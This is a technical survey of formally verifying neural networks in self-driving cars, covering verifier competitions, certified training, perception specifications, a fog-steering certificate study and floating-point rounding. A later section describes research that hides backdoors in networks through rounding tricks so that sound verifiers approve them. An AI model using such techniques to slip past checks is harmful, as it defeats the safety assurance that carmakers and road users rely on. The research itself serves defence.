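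On the transformer benchmark, a verifier called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This result needs independent confirmation, because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks and the transformer benchmark is bad at exposing false proofs. Its designers had removed the problems for which they could find counterexamples.

Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a required counterexample. NeuralSAT had 94 such answers, and α,β-CROWN had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had built it in two months, mainly by having an AI model write the code. A clean record on a few thousand problems does not prove that a verifier is sound. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

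### The distance to a driving model

NVIDIA released the driving model Alpamayo-R1-10B in October 2025. Going by its name, it has about 10 billion parameters, roughly 70 times as many as VGG-16 and 130,000 times as many as the largest transformer in the table. That transformer has about twice as many parameters as ALVINN, a driving network from 1989.

Alpamayo needs 21.52 gigabytes of accelerator memory, according to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reports that the program that runs it has 3,462 lines of Python, less than half the length of the C code in the first seL4 proof. But a proof about those lines would reveal almost nothing about how the car drives, because its driving behaviour is encoded in the model's parameters.

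The network inside a production car may be smaller, because developers often use a large teacher model to train a smaller one that runs faster. SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims New AI Tech Brings 'Humanlike Thinking' To Self-Driving Cars* (2026) names the Mercedes-Benz CLA as the first car to use Alpamayo, but describes the model as more of a teacher that carmakers can adapt.

Alpamayo's design also makes a proof harder. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes two stages. First, a vision-language model reads the camera images, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, and writes a short explanation that links a driving decision to its causes. A second network, the action expert, then turns random noise into a trajectory in several steps, guided by the first network's internal data.

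Both stages are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to set how much each part of the input counts. Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, then applies a function called softmax to turn the results into weights. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) says transformers are harder to verify because of these two operations, and that the standard linear bounds on the products may not be tight enough for real-world models.

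Splitting also helps less with a product than with a ReLU. Once the verifier has split a ReLU at zero, both cases are exactly linear. A product remains curved however small the pieces are, so linear bounds on it always have some error. Halving the range of both factors cuts the error of the best linear bounds to a quarter.

The written explanation also makes the proof harder. The first network produces it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A tiny change in the image could therefore change one token and everything after it. A proof would have to cover every explanation that the images in X could lead to. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. If the vocabulary had 50,000 tokens, for example, there would be about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows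 that a verifier that can only run a language model and observe its output would, in the worst case, have to try every text in the set it is checking. The alternative is to restrict the texts to a set with a simple formal description.

The action expert is hard to verify because it runs several times in a row. The bounds from one step become the input set for the next, so any looseness compounds. If each step made the range 1.5 times too wide (an invented figure), ten steps would make it about 58 times too wide. The starting noise is also an input, so developers would have to fix it in advance or prove the property for a range of noise values.

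Alpamayo is not unusual among recent driving systems. Those that Guan and colleagues survey include other transformers, planners that generate trajectories from noise, and models that use language to choose an action.

Some researchers are trying to verify larger networks by spreading the calculation over several processors, as in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). This can provide the memory a large network needs, but the bounds also have to be tight enough to prove the property. Two of the competition's verifiers offer a weaker guarantee for large networks. They run the network on many sample inputs and calculate limits that hold with a stated probability. This can be useful evidence, but rare inputs could still violate the property, including those an attacker might look for.

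### Training a network to be easier to verify

Two networks can compute the same function and differ greatly in how easy they are to verify. For inputs from 0 to 1, the following network gives the same outputs as the earlier example:

g(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − x)

Interval arithmetic now succeeds at the first attempt. The value 0.5 − x lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so the ReLU's value and the network's output both lie in [0, 0.5]. The original network subtracted one large number from another, and interval arithmetic can't detect that the two cancel.

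Certified training makes a network easier to verify. Ordinary training reduces the network's error on each training image. Certified training also uses a simple method, such as interval arithmetic, to compute a bound on the worst error over a small set of images around each training image, and reduces that bound. The network learns to give the right answer and to keep these bounds tight.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers for a mix of the two aims. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The permitted change is the number of steps, out of 255, by which each colour value may vary.

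| Images and permitted change | Network | Classified correctly | Proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | standard | 84% | 66% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 steps | wide | 85% | 60% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | standard | 57% | 35% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | wide | 58% | 35% | 1% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | standard | 41% | 28% | 2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 step | wide | 42% | 28% | 4% |

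Certified training greatly reduces accuracy. Networks trained only for accuracy routinely classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Certified training lowers this to about 84% for changes of 2 steps and to 57% for changes of 8 steps. Even 8 steps are a small change compared with rain on a lens or low sun. A carmaker would gain little from a pedestrian detector proven robust to slight changes in brightness if it missed many more pedestrians in ordinary frames.

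Verification still takes a lot of computing time after certified training. The timeouts alone used about 35 days. The timeouts also make it hard to tell which network is better. With changes of 2 steps, the wide CIFAR-10 network was proved robust on fewer images than the standard one. But if it were robust on every image that timed out, its share of robust images would rise to about 75%, while the standard network could reach at most 73%.

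*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues against the alternative of limiting how strongly a transformer's output can react to any change in its input. The limits for separate layers multiply, so if each of ten layers can double a change, the guarantee is only that the output changes by at most 1,024 times as much as the input. Strict limits on every layer would give a tighter guarantee, but they would also prevent the network from focusing its attention sharply on the relevant part of the input.

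## Stating what a camera-based network must get right

A verifier needs both the input set X and the safe outputs Y as formulas. For a pedestrian detector, the requirement would be that the output contains a box around every pedestrian in the image. X would then be the set of all images that show a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to describe that set by conditions on pixel values. A pedestrian can be 300 pixels tall or 20, darker or lighter than the background, half hidden behind a van, or carrying a mattress. If a formula could pick out exactly these images, a carmaker could run it in the car instead of the network.

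Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification could be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and suspect that nobody can write one for some tasks. A person can judge any single image, so developers use labelled photographs in place of a definition. But the labelled set is finite, and the car's camera will record images outside it.

Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the whole car instead, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, takes this approach. But a proof about the whole car still needs some fact about the network. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) describes perception contracts, which assume a limit on the network's error. Someone then has to justify that limit.

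### A definition learned from examples

Audi developed a network that reads camera images and computes the next point for the car to steer towards. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, 2019) wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. But the condition "the road bends to the right" is as hard to express in pixels as "pedestrian". Allowing every possible image as input doesn't work either, because the verifier then always finds counterexamples that no road camera would record, such as images without texture.

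They therefore trained a second, smaller network, called a characterizer, to recognise right-hand bends from the values of neurons near the end of the driving network. The verifier then searches for values of those neurons at which the characterizer reports a right-hand bend and the driving network steers far left. The verifier analyses only the last few layers, which also makes the problem much smaller.

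To exclude unrealistic values, the researchers limited these neurons to the ranges observed on training images from a section of the German A9 motorway. The proof therefore applies only while the neurons stay within those ranges, which the car has to check as it drives.

Under these assumptions, they proved that the network's suggested steering is never far left in a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it is never straight ahead there, which would also take the car off the road. The characterizer did little better than chance at detecting traffic in the next lane. The researchers suspect that the driving network discards this information before its last layers.

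The characterizer can also fail to recognise a bend, and the proof doesn't cover the bends it misses. If images of missed bends make up a share γ of all images, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. If γ were, for example, 1%, a car processing ten frames a second would meet an uncovered frame every ten seconds on average. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) proposes using a large vision-language model to recognise such concepts, but that model is also a trained network and can make mistakes.

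### Stability around one photograph

Most researchers prove local robustness around one labelled photograph, which lets them avoid defining "pedestrian". The label establishes that the photograph shows a pedestrian, and the permitted changes to the image are too small to remove that pedestrian.

For a detector, the specification must also define a correct box. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In *Verification for Object Detection*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024) required the IoU to stay above a threshold, such as 0.5, for every permitted change to an image.

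Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 10 pixels wide and 20 tall, and bound propagation shows that each edge of the predicted box is at most one pixel off. Interval arithmetic treats the areas separately:

- shared area: between 8 × 18 = 144 and 10 × 20 = 200
- predicted area: between 8 × 18 = 144 and 12 × 22 = 264
- total area covered: at most 200 + 264 − 144 = 320
- IoU: at least 144 / 320 = 0.45

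This fails to prove that the IoU meets the threshold of 0.5. But no single box can have both the smallest shared area and the largest predicted area. Cohen and colleagues showed that the lowest IoU always occurs when every edge is at one end of its range, so a program only has to check a few boxes. Here the smallest box has the lowest IoU, 144 / 200 = 0.72, so the proof succeeds.

They tested this on 40 synthetic images of a runway in Reykjavík, each 256 by 256 pixels. Their network always outputs one box. The largest noise they allowed was 0.002 per pixel, or about half of one step on the 0-to-255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

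A car's detector has to find an unknown number of objects. It produces many overlapping candidate boxes, and a step called non-maximum suppression deletes any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one. When two pedestrians walk close together, a slight change in the scores can change which boxes remain. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) lists this step among the reasons guarantees for detectors are hard to obtain, and describes certified defences for detection as still at an early stage. The paper's detector limits how strongly some of its layers react to changes in the image. It withstood attacks better in tests, but it comes with no proof of robustness.

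The specification for the reduced YOLOv2 detector in the 2026 competition, which Ladner and colleagues describe, avoids the difficulty because it applies to the 845 candidate boxes before the suppression step. It requires only one correct box, so it would still hold if the network also added boxes around pedestrians who aren't there, and a car with that network might brake for no reason.

A proof that covers only small pixel changes leaves out most of what happens on a street. If a pedestrian in a dark coat takes one step sideways, some pixels change from nearly white to nearly black, far more than verifiers usually allow. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) points out that such proofs cover only small regions around the reference images. Another example is a stop sign in *Verification of Neural Networks* (Eramo, Fanni and colleagues, 2022), where a few graffiti marks can make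 a network read the sign as a speed limit. The marks cover little of the image, but they change those pixels a lot.

Robustness to small pixel changes in familiar images also gives no assurance about unfamiliar ones, such as another country's signs, which differ by more than that. One of the competition's traffic-sign networks classifies 96% of German test signs correctly, but only 88% of Belgian signs and 81.5% of Chinese signs from the classes they share.

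Allowing larger pixel changes doesn't solve this. A set of changes large enough to turn day into night also includes countless noise patterns that no camera could record, and a network may fail on those even if it handles real nights well.

### Changes with a physical meaning

A specification can instead describe a real-world change, such as a change in brightness. This adds the same amount to every pixel, so one number describes it. For the runway images, Cohen and colleagues allowed brightness changes ten times as large as the noise. But a proof about brightness doesn't cover shadows, because a shadow darkens only part of the image.

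A moving camera is harder to model because near objects shift more in the image than distant ones. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark uses detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms to calculate what a camera would record from slightly different positions. Its networks classify indoor objects in images of 32 by 56 pixels. Typically, the camera may rotate by 0.00025 degrees or move by 0.01 millimetres, the distance a car at 20 mph travels in about a microsecond.

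When no formula describes the change, researchers can train a network to generate the images. In one competition benchmark, a generator produces the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. The generator takes five inputs: the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. This gives "a vehicle 12 metres ahead" a formal definition, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce, which may not include trailers or vehicles on fire.

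### Steering between clear weather and fog

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied this kind of specification to networks that steer a simulated car in fog, at night and in low sun. They first tried a standard formula for fog, in which a share t of the light from an object reaches the camera and the fog's own colour makes up the rest:

pixel in fog = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × fog colour

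The formula's fog looked fairly similar to the fog in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. But the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog, so a proof about the formula would have been misleading.

They turned to pairs of CARLA images instead. Each pair shows the same view from the same camera position, once in clear conditions and once in, for example, fog. A number s from 0 to 1 blends the two:

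x(s) = clear + s × (condition − clear)

The smallest network receives 84 × 28 × 3 = 7,056 pixel values, but the verifier has only one unknown, s, for each camera position. It divides the range of s into 16 pieces and uses bound propagation to compute limits on the steering output for each piece.

The researchers used two roads, a highway and an urban arterial road. For each road they trained one network on clear images only and another on all four conditions. The highway networks have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs, and the arterial ones 50,944 and 101,888. Such small networks are hard to train well, so the researchers trained each one using a larger network that they did not try to verify. The simulated car, a Tesla Model 3, drove at a constant 20 mph, and the network controlled only the steering.

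To stay in its lane, the car may move sideways by at most half the difference between the lane's width and its own:

(3.500 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 metres

The researchers converted this distance into a steering tolerance. A constant steering error e turns the car further and further from the direction of the lane, so the sideways offset y grows with the square of the time T that the error lasts:

y = v² × T² × e / (2L)

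Here v is the speed, 8.94 metres a second, and L is the distance between the axles, 3.005 metres. The researchers set T to 1.85 seconds. An offset of 0.668 metres then corresponds to a steering error of 0.84 degrees. The network outputs steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, so the tolerance is 0.0120.

At regular camera positions along the road, the verifier calculates an upper bound on how far the blended image can move the steering from its value on the clear image. It then averages these bounds over the route. A network gets a certificate if the average stays within 0.0120 for every choice of the blending strength s, including choices that differ from one position to the next. The arterial road has 133 positions, so trying only ten strengths at each would mean 10¹³³ combinations. The verifier's calculation takes a few minutes on one graphics chip.

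The researchers also drove three laps with each network in each condition. The table gives the car's largest offset from the centre of the lane and the verifier's verdict. The clear condition needs no verdict, because the deviation from the clear image is zero by definition.

| Road and training | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | 0.28 m | 0.40 m, certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
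| Highway, all four | 0.12 m | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
| Arterial, clear only | 0.42 m | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified | left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, all four | 0.40 m | 0.59 m, not certified | 0.30 m, not certified | 0.67 m, certified |

The verifier gave no certificate in any of the five cases where the car left its lane. In ten of the twelve cases with a verdict, the verdict matched whether the car stayed in its lane. The exceptions were fog and night for the arterial network trained on all four conditions, where the car stayed in its lane without a certificate. No constant strength of either condition pushed the network's average deviation beyond the tolerance, but some patterns of varying strength along the road pushed it 18% beyond in fog and 21% beyond at night. Real fog is patchy, but rarely in the pattern that disturbs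 the steering most.

The arterial network trained only on clear images had an average deviation of 0.69 of the tolerance in full fog and 0.37 in full low sun, so it would have passed a check of those two conditions alone. At intermediate strengths, the deviation exceeded the tolerance, rising to 1.01 in fog (at s = 0.41) and 1.87 in low sun (at s = 0.60). This is good evidence that a network can deviate most between the conditions that developers test.

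It doesn't explain why the car left its lane, although Ghalan and colleagues suggest it does. They drove the laps at full strength, where the average deviation was within the tolerance, and they have not yet driven at intermediate strengths. Something else must have caused the departures, perhaps a large error on part of the road that didn't show in the average.

### What the steering certificates do not prove

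The averaging is the weakest part of the method. The tolerance describes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, in which the car travels about 17 metres, but the average covers a lap of more than two kilometres. Suppose the steering is wrong by ten times the tolerance at three consecutive positions and perfect at the other 130. The average error is then 3 × 10 / 133 = 0.23 times the tolerance, so the network gets its certificate even though an error of that size would take the car out of its lane in about 0.6 seconds. Errors to the left and right also cancel in the average. Ghalan and colleagues first judged each network by its worst image, but this rejected networks that drove without trouble.

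The certificate also does not account for how well the network steers in clear conditions. The arterial network trained on all four conditions used 0.40 of its 0.668 metres on a clear road, yet the verifier allowed fog, night or low sun to add up to another 0.668 metres. In low sun, this network was certified but used the entire available width when driven.

The researchers chose T from the highway, where they looked for the steering error at which laps began to fail. The good agreement there is therefore partly a result of the fit, and the arterial road is a fairer test. The highway verdicts stay the same over a wide range of T, but the deviation of 1.01 in fog would fall within the tolerance if T were 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85.

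A blended image also differs from an image of thinner fog. Suppose dense fog lets through 60% of the light from a nearby lane marking and 20% from a distant one. According to the fog formula, fog half as dense lets through the square roots of these shares, about 77% and 45%. A blend matches the nearby marking at s = 0.56 and the distant one at s = 0.69, so no single blend matches both. A proof for every s therefore doesn't cover every density of fog. The researchers left out rain because CARLA draws it with a random element that two fixed images can't represent.

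The tolerance shrinks with the square of the speed. With the same T, it would fall from 0.84 degrees at 20 mph to 0.21 degrees at 40 mph. A certificate for a highway at 20 mph is therefore of limited use for ordinary highway driving.

All of the evidence comes from a simulator. The network never had to brake or recognise a pedestrian, and a conventional controller steered through the arterial road's two intersections. The certificate covers only 133 camera positions on that road, about 14 metres apart. If the car drifts sideways, its camera views the road from a position that the verifier did not check. Ghalan and colleagues present the method as a complement to simulation, which seems right, since developers can use the calculation to decide where to drive next.

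### Training a network on its own specification

Developers can also include the specification in the training. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues tried this in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), using a JetBot, a small robot car with a camera, on a track made of Lego road plates. They took 385 photographs and marked the centre of the track in each. Their network has 234,136 parameters, takes a greyscale image of 112 by 112 pixels, and outputs the two coordinates of the centre.

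The specification requires that if every pixel of an image x is within ε of a photograph x₀, each output coordinate for x is within δ of the output for x₀. This compares the network with itself and not with the true centre of the track. A network that gives the same point for every image satisfies the specification perfectly, much like a braking limiter that always returns 0. The training therefore has to reward accuracy as well:

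total loss = prediction error + λ × logical loss

The logical loss measures how badly the network violates the specification, and λ sets its weight. A differentiable logic calculates this loss by replacing true and false with numbers from 0 to 1, so that training can reduce the loss gradually. In the version that Bukhari and colleagues used, "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values and "A or B" the larger. If "the first coordinate is stable" has the value 0.9 and "the second coordinate is stable" has 0.4, the whole requirement has the value 0.4, and training adjusts the network to raise the second value.

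The specification covers every image near x₀, but training can't try them all, so an algorithm searches for the nearby image that violates the requirement most. The logical loss uses the image it finds, though the search may miss a worse one. The logic used to turn the specification into a loss must also be sound, which *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) defines to mean that a low loss guarantees the network meets its specification.

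Training with the logical loss greatly increased the share of predictions that satisfied the requirement in tests, but the attempt to prove it failed. α,β-CROWN could not handle a network that outputs coordinates without modification. Of four other verifiers, one returned "unknown", two did not support the network's layers, and one stopped with an error. A further tool, NNV, did compute limits on the output:

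| Permitted change per pixel | Training | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | ordinary | 9 to 107 | 19 to 97 |
| 0.001 | with logical loss | 8 to 107 | 15 to 97 |
| 0.01 | either | 1 to 112 | 1 to 112 |

The image is 112 pixels wide, so even for the smaller change, the bounds allow the centre of the track to be almost anywhere. Bukhari and colleagues conclude that the network is sensitive to small changes. But the bounds may be loose, as with interval arithmetic on the two-neuron network, and the real output could be much steadier. The logical loss didn't help here, and the bounds became slightly wider. Certified training, by contrast, directly reduces the computed bounds.

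Some of these failures may be out of date. By 2026, α,β-CROWN supported the layer types that two of the other verifiers had rejected. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) has since combined differentiable logics with more flexible input sets, in which each input can have its own range.

Better tools would still prove stability only around the photographs Bukhari and colleagues took. The researchers suggest also labelling the left and right edges of the track. Developers could then require the predicted centre to lie between the two edges, which is closer to what a driver needs than a prediction that merely stays the same.

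## Whether the proved network is the one that runs in the car

A proof about a carmaker's pedestrian detector almost always concerns a function on exact real numbers, but the car runs a program that rounds. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) treats one network as several functions: the ideal one, the one computed in 32-bit floating point, and the one computed in low-precision fixed point. A proof about the ideal function doesn't automatically hold for the others.

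### From the trained network to the accelerator

Developers usually export a trained network to ONNX, a standard file format. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes this conversion as largely manual and unverified. A mistake such as swapping the red and blue channels would produce a different network. Most published proofs are about the exported file, so an export error can't invalidate them if the car loads that file. If the car runs the original code instead, someone has to show that the code agrees with the exported file, and comparing the two on test images catches only the larger mistakes.

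A separate program resizes each camera frame and rescales its pixel values before the network receives it. A proof about the network alone doesn't cover this program. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an experiment in which including camera noise and image processing changed accuracy by 6%.

The next step is often quantisation, which replaces the network's floating-point numbers with small whole numbers to save memory and time. *QNNRepair* (2023) gives the usual formula for turning a value r into a whole number q:

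q = round(r/S + Z)

S is the step between neighbouring values and Z is an offset. With S = 0.01 and Z = 0, a weight of 0.437 becomes 44, which stands for 0.44. Each weight can be off by up to 0.005, so a neuron with 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1 could be off by up to 5. In practice most of these errors cancel, but a proof has to cover the worst case. *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (2023) computes an upper limit ρ on how far the outputs of the original and quantised networks can differ over a set of inputs. If no score can change by more than ρ, and the original network is proved to always score "pedestrian" more than 2ρ above every other class, then "pedestrian" also has the highest score in the quantised network.

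A compiler then turns the network into jobs for the accelerator, often merging layers to save time. If one layer computes a weighted sum and the next multiplies it by a constant, the compiler can multiply the weights by that constant in advance. The result is the same in exact arithmetic, but the rounding differs. seL4's developers could prove that their compiled binary does the same thing as the C code. For a network, the equivalent proof would have to limit how far the compiled version's outputs can differ from the original's.

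Finally, the accelerator runs a small program for each job, called a kernel, which is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. Different kernels can compute the same layer, and the software may choose between them while the car is running. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a report that the ONNX runtime's choice on graphics chips varied from run to run. The same file on the same chip could therefore give slightly different outputs for the same image. Engineers need to make the software use the same kernel every time or prove a limit that covers every option.

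### A sum that depends on its order

These variations matter because floating-point addition gives different results in different orders. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian when a score exceeds 0.05, and the score is

64 + 0.03 + 0.03 − 64

The exact answer is 0.06. But in 16-bit floating point, the numbers just above 64 are 0.0625 apart, and those just below are 0.03125 apart. Adding 0.03 to 64 therefore rounds back to 64.

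| Order of addition | Result | Pedestrian reported? |
|---|---|---|
| ((64 + 0.03) + 0.03) − 64 | 0 | no |
| (64 + 0.03) + (0.03 − 64) | 0.03125 | no |
| (64 − 64) + (0.03 + 0.03) | 0.06 | yes |

An accelerator that adds pairs of numbers in parallel might use the middle order, while an ordinary processor adding from left to right would use the first. Many accelerators add 16-bit products in a 32-bit format, which makes such errors much smaller but doesn't remove them.

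### Certified networks that broke their guarantees

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for cases where rounding invalidates a proof. They trained two small image classifiers, one on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10 photographs, and checked them with MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They darkened each test image until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust on it. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a mistake, and added tiny random changes until the network misclassified the image when it was actually run.

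They did this for 32 images from each set on five implementations of the same network. The table shows the number of images for which they found a permitted change that altered the classification, although MIPVerify had ruled out any such change.

| Implementation | Digits, of 32 | Photographs, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
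| Graphics chip, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics chip, cuDNN's implicit matrix method | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics chip, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

Of the 320 attempts, 82 succeeded, including 32 with the Winograd method, which is faster but rounds more. Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images at the very edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so this success rate doesn't measure how many certificates are false in general. CROWN, a bound-propagation method with looser limits, proved none of these edge cases. But when the researchers could also choose the network's weights, they fooled CROWN on all five implementations.

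An attacker who supplies the network can do much more damage. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network in which one neuron computes ω − ω + 1 for a huge number ω. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. MIPVerify's solver adds the terms in a different order, loses the 1 in rounding and gets 0, so it misses everything the network does when this neuron is active. The researchers tried 8,500 parameter settings with each of three solvers, and MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time. It still failed in the vast majority of cases when they disguised ω by spreading it over 20 or 50 layers.

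Zombori and colleagues used this neuron to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier. A brighter pixel in the image's top left corner triggers it, and the verifier gives the same results as for the original network. They found that small random changes to the weights disable this attack, but they expect others are possible. A carmaker that buys a network from a supplier can't assume that a verifier would find such a backdoor.

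In *No Soundness in the Real World*, the networks are triggered by features of the computation, such as the order of summation or the precision of the arithmetic, as Murray (2026) explains in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The four-number sum above could serve as such a trigger, since its result depends on the order of addition. Such a network can classify correctly on a test bench and swap its classes in the car. The ideal function is harmless, so even a verifier that makes no rounding errors of its own will approve it. The researchers report that their networks mislead every sound verifier they know of.

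Murray's experiments suggest that rounding is a small problem for an honestly trained 32-bit network but a serious one if an attacker can influence the weights. He tested a formally verified program that certifies robustness using exact fractions. On three ordinary networks, he found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, far too small to matter in practice. At the usual sizes of change, he searched ordinary 8-bit images and found none. He then altered the networks by adding large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic but increase the rounding errors. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and the program issued false certificates for at least 24, 204 and 370 test images on the three networks.

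### Leaving room for rounding

A certificate can allow for rounding by demanding a larger lead for the winning class. Murray's method starts with a limit L on how much the lead can shrink in exact arithmetic for each unit of change in the image. For changes of size up to ε, the network is robust if

lead − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

E₁ is an upper limit on the rounding error in the lead for the original image, and E₂ is the same limit for every permitted altered version of it. If the lead is 0.50, L·ε is 0.30 and each error limit is 0.05, a margin of 0.10 remains and the proof succeeds. If each error limit is 0.12, the proof fails, even though the network might well be robust. The error limits hold whatever order the computer uses to add the products within each neuron.

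For handwritten digits, allowing for 32-bit rounding reduced the share of certified images only from 95.74% to 95.50%. For CIFAR-10, the share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, though using measurements from a 64-bit run of the network raised it to 32.95%. Murray found that the loss grows with the size of the input relative to the permitted change, which is a problem for cameras. A colour frame of 1920 by 1200 pixels has 2,250 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so at similar brightness its overall size, by Murray's measure, is about 47 times as large.

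The method certified nothing with 16-bit arithmetic. It doesn't yet cover merged operations, hardware-specific programs or reduced-precision accelerators, which a car is likely to use. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that applies it is unverified Python.

### Networks that calculate with whole numbers

Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, provided no intermediate sum exceeds the largest number the computer can store. A fully quantised network can therefore avoid the ordering problem, and engineers can verify the quantised version directly.

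Jia and Rinard describe a way to get the same benefit from floating-point hardware. If every weight and every neuron's value is a multiple of 0.1, each exact sum of products is a multiple of 0.01. As long as the hardware's error stays below 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact sum. A computed value of 0.2732, for example, becomes 0.27.

Proofs are hard to find for quantised networks, which compute with whole numbers. α,β-CROWN works with real numbers, so quantised networks generally need different methods. No verifier found a single proof for the competition's traffic-sign networks, which are an extreme case of quantisation.

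For a network with few inputs, engineers can skip the verifier. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) rounds the inputs to a limited set of values and runs the deployed program on every combination. Five inputs with 100 values each make 10 billion combinations, which would take less than three hours to run at a million a second. The result holds for the actual program, including its rounding, if it always calculates the same way. This could work for a small controller that receives distances and speeds, but not for a network that receives images.

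### Checking the verifier, the code and the compiler

A verifier can produce a certificate that a simpler program checks. For the two-neuron network from earlier, the claim might be that the output never exceeds 0.6. If the second neuron is off, the output equals x and x is at most 0.5. A counterexample in that case would need x ≤ 0.5 and x > 0.6, and subtracting one inequality from the other gives 0 < −0.1, which is impossible. The certificate lists every case and states how to combine that case's inequalities into such a contradiction. The checker only has to do the arithmetic and confirm that no case is missing.

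The verifier Marabou can produce such certificates, but its built-in checker also uses floating-point numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a slower checker, written in the language Imandra, that uses exact arithmetic. An exact checker should reject a false proof of Zombori's network, because the claimed contradiction would not hold in exact arithmetic. It would not help with the networks in *No Soundness in the Real World*, where the proof about the ideal function is correct. Doing the whole proof inside a general-purpose proof assistant is much harder. According to *Vehicle* (2024), the largest network verified entirely this way had a few hundred neurons.

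Engineers can instead verify the program that runs the network, since its code fixes many of the details that ONNX leaves open. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give a simple example of what this can reveal. The function x / (|x| + 1) never decreases as x grows, but its 32-bit version gives 0.9375 for 15 and about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger number. They tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. These tools are far from handling a car's perception network. On average, they gave the right answer in 11% of cases, the wrong one in 3%, and no answer in the rest.

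A proof about the code doesn't rule out errors introduced by the compiler. A carmaker could write a small network in Pancake, or another language with a verified compiler, and run it on the main processor. For a large network, a verified compiler would need precise definitions of the network file format and the accelerator's instructions. ONNX, one such file format, doesn't specify the order of operations, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe automatic conversion with correctness guarantees as an ideal, not as something developers already have.

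### What a trusted platform adds

A proof about one network file doesn't cover a different file that the car might load. To detect a substitution, the carmaker can compute a cryptographic hash of the verified file, a short code that practically any change to the file would alter, and sign it. When the car starts, a small trusted program recomputes the hash and blocks the network if the result differs from the signed hash. The signature should also cover the runtime and its settings, because these affect how the network's calculations are rounded. Signing doesn't protect against a backdoor that was already in the file when the carmaker signed it.

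The weights also have to stay unchanged in memory. Flipping one bit can turn a 32-bit weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The kernel and the IOMMU can make the weights read-only, but protecting them from random hardware faults also requires error-correcting memory or repeated checks of the hash.

A fixed execution order makes the network's output repeatable, so a test on one car is evidence about every car with the same hardware and software. To fix the order, engineers have to switch off the automatic choice of methods and set how the accelerator divides each sum, which may slow the network. seL4 can't enforce the order, because the runtime, the accelerator's driver and the accelerator's internal software control it.

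### After an update

Retraining changes the weights, and a small change can invalidate a proof. If retraining changed the 0.5 in the two-neuron network to 0.65, the largest output would rise from 0.5 to 0.65 and exceed the limit of 0.6. Repeating the original training doesn't reliably reproduce the original network. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which running the same training on different platforms led to a 2.9% difference in accuracy.

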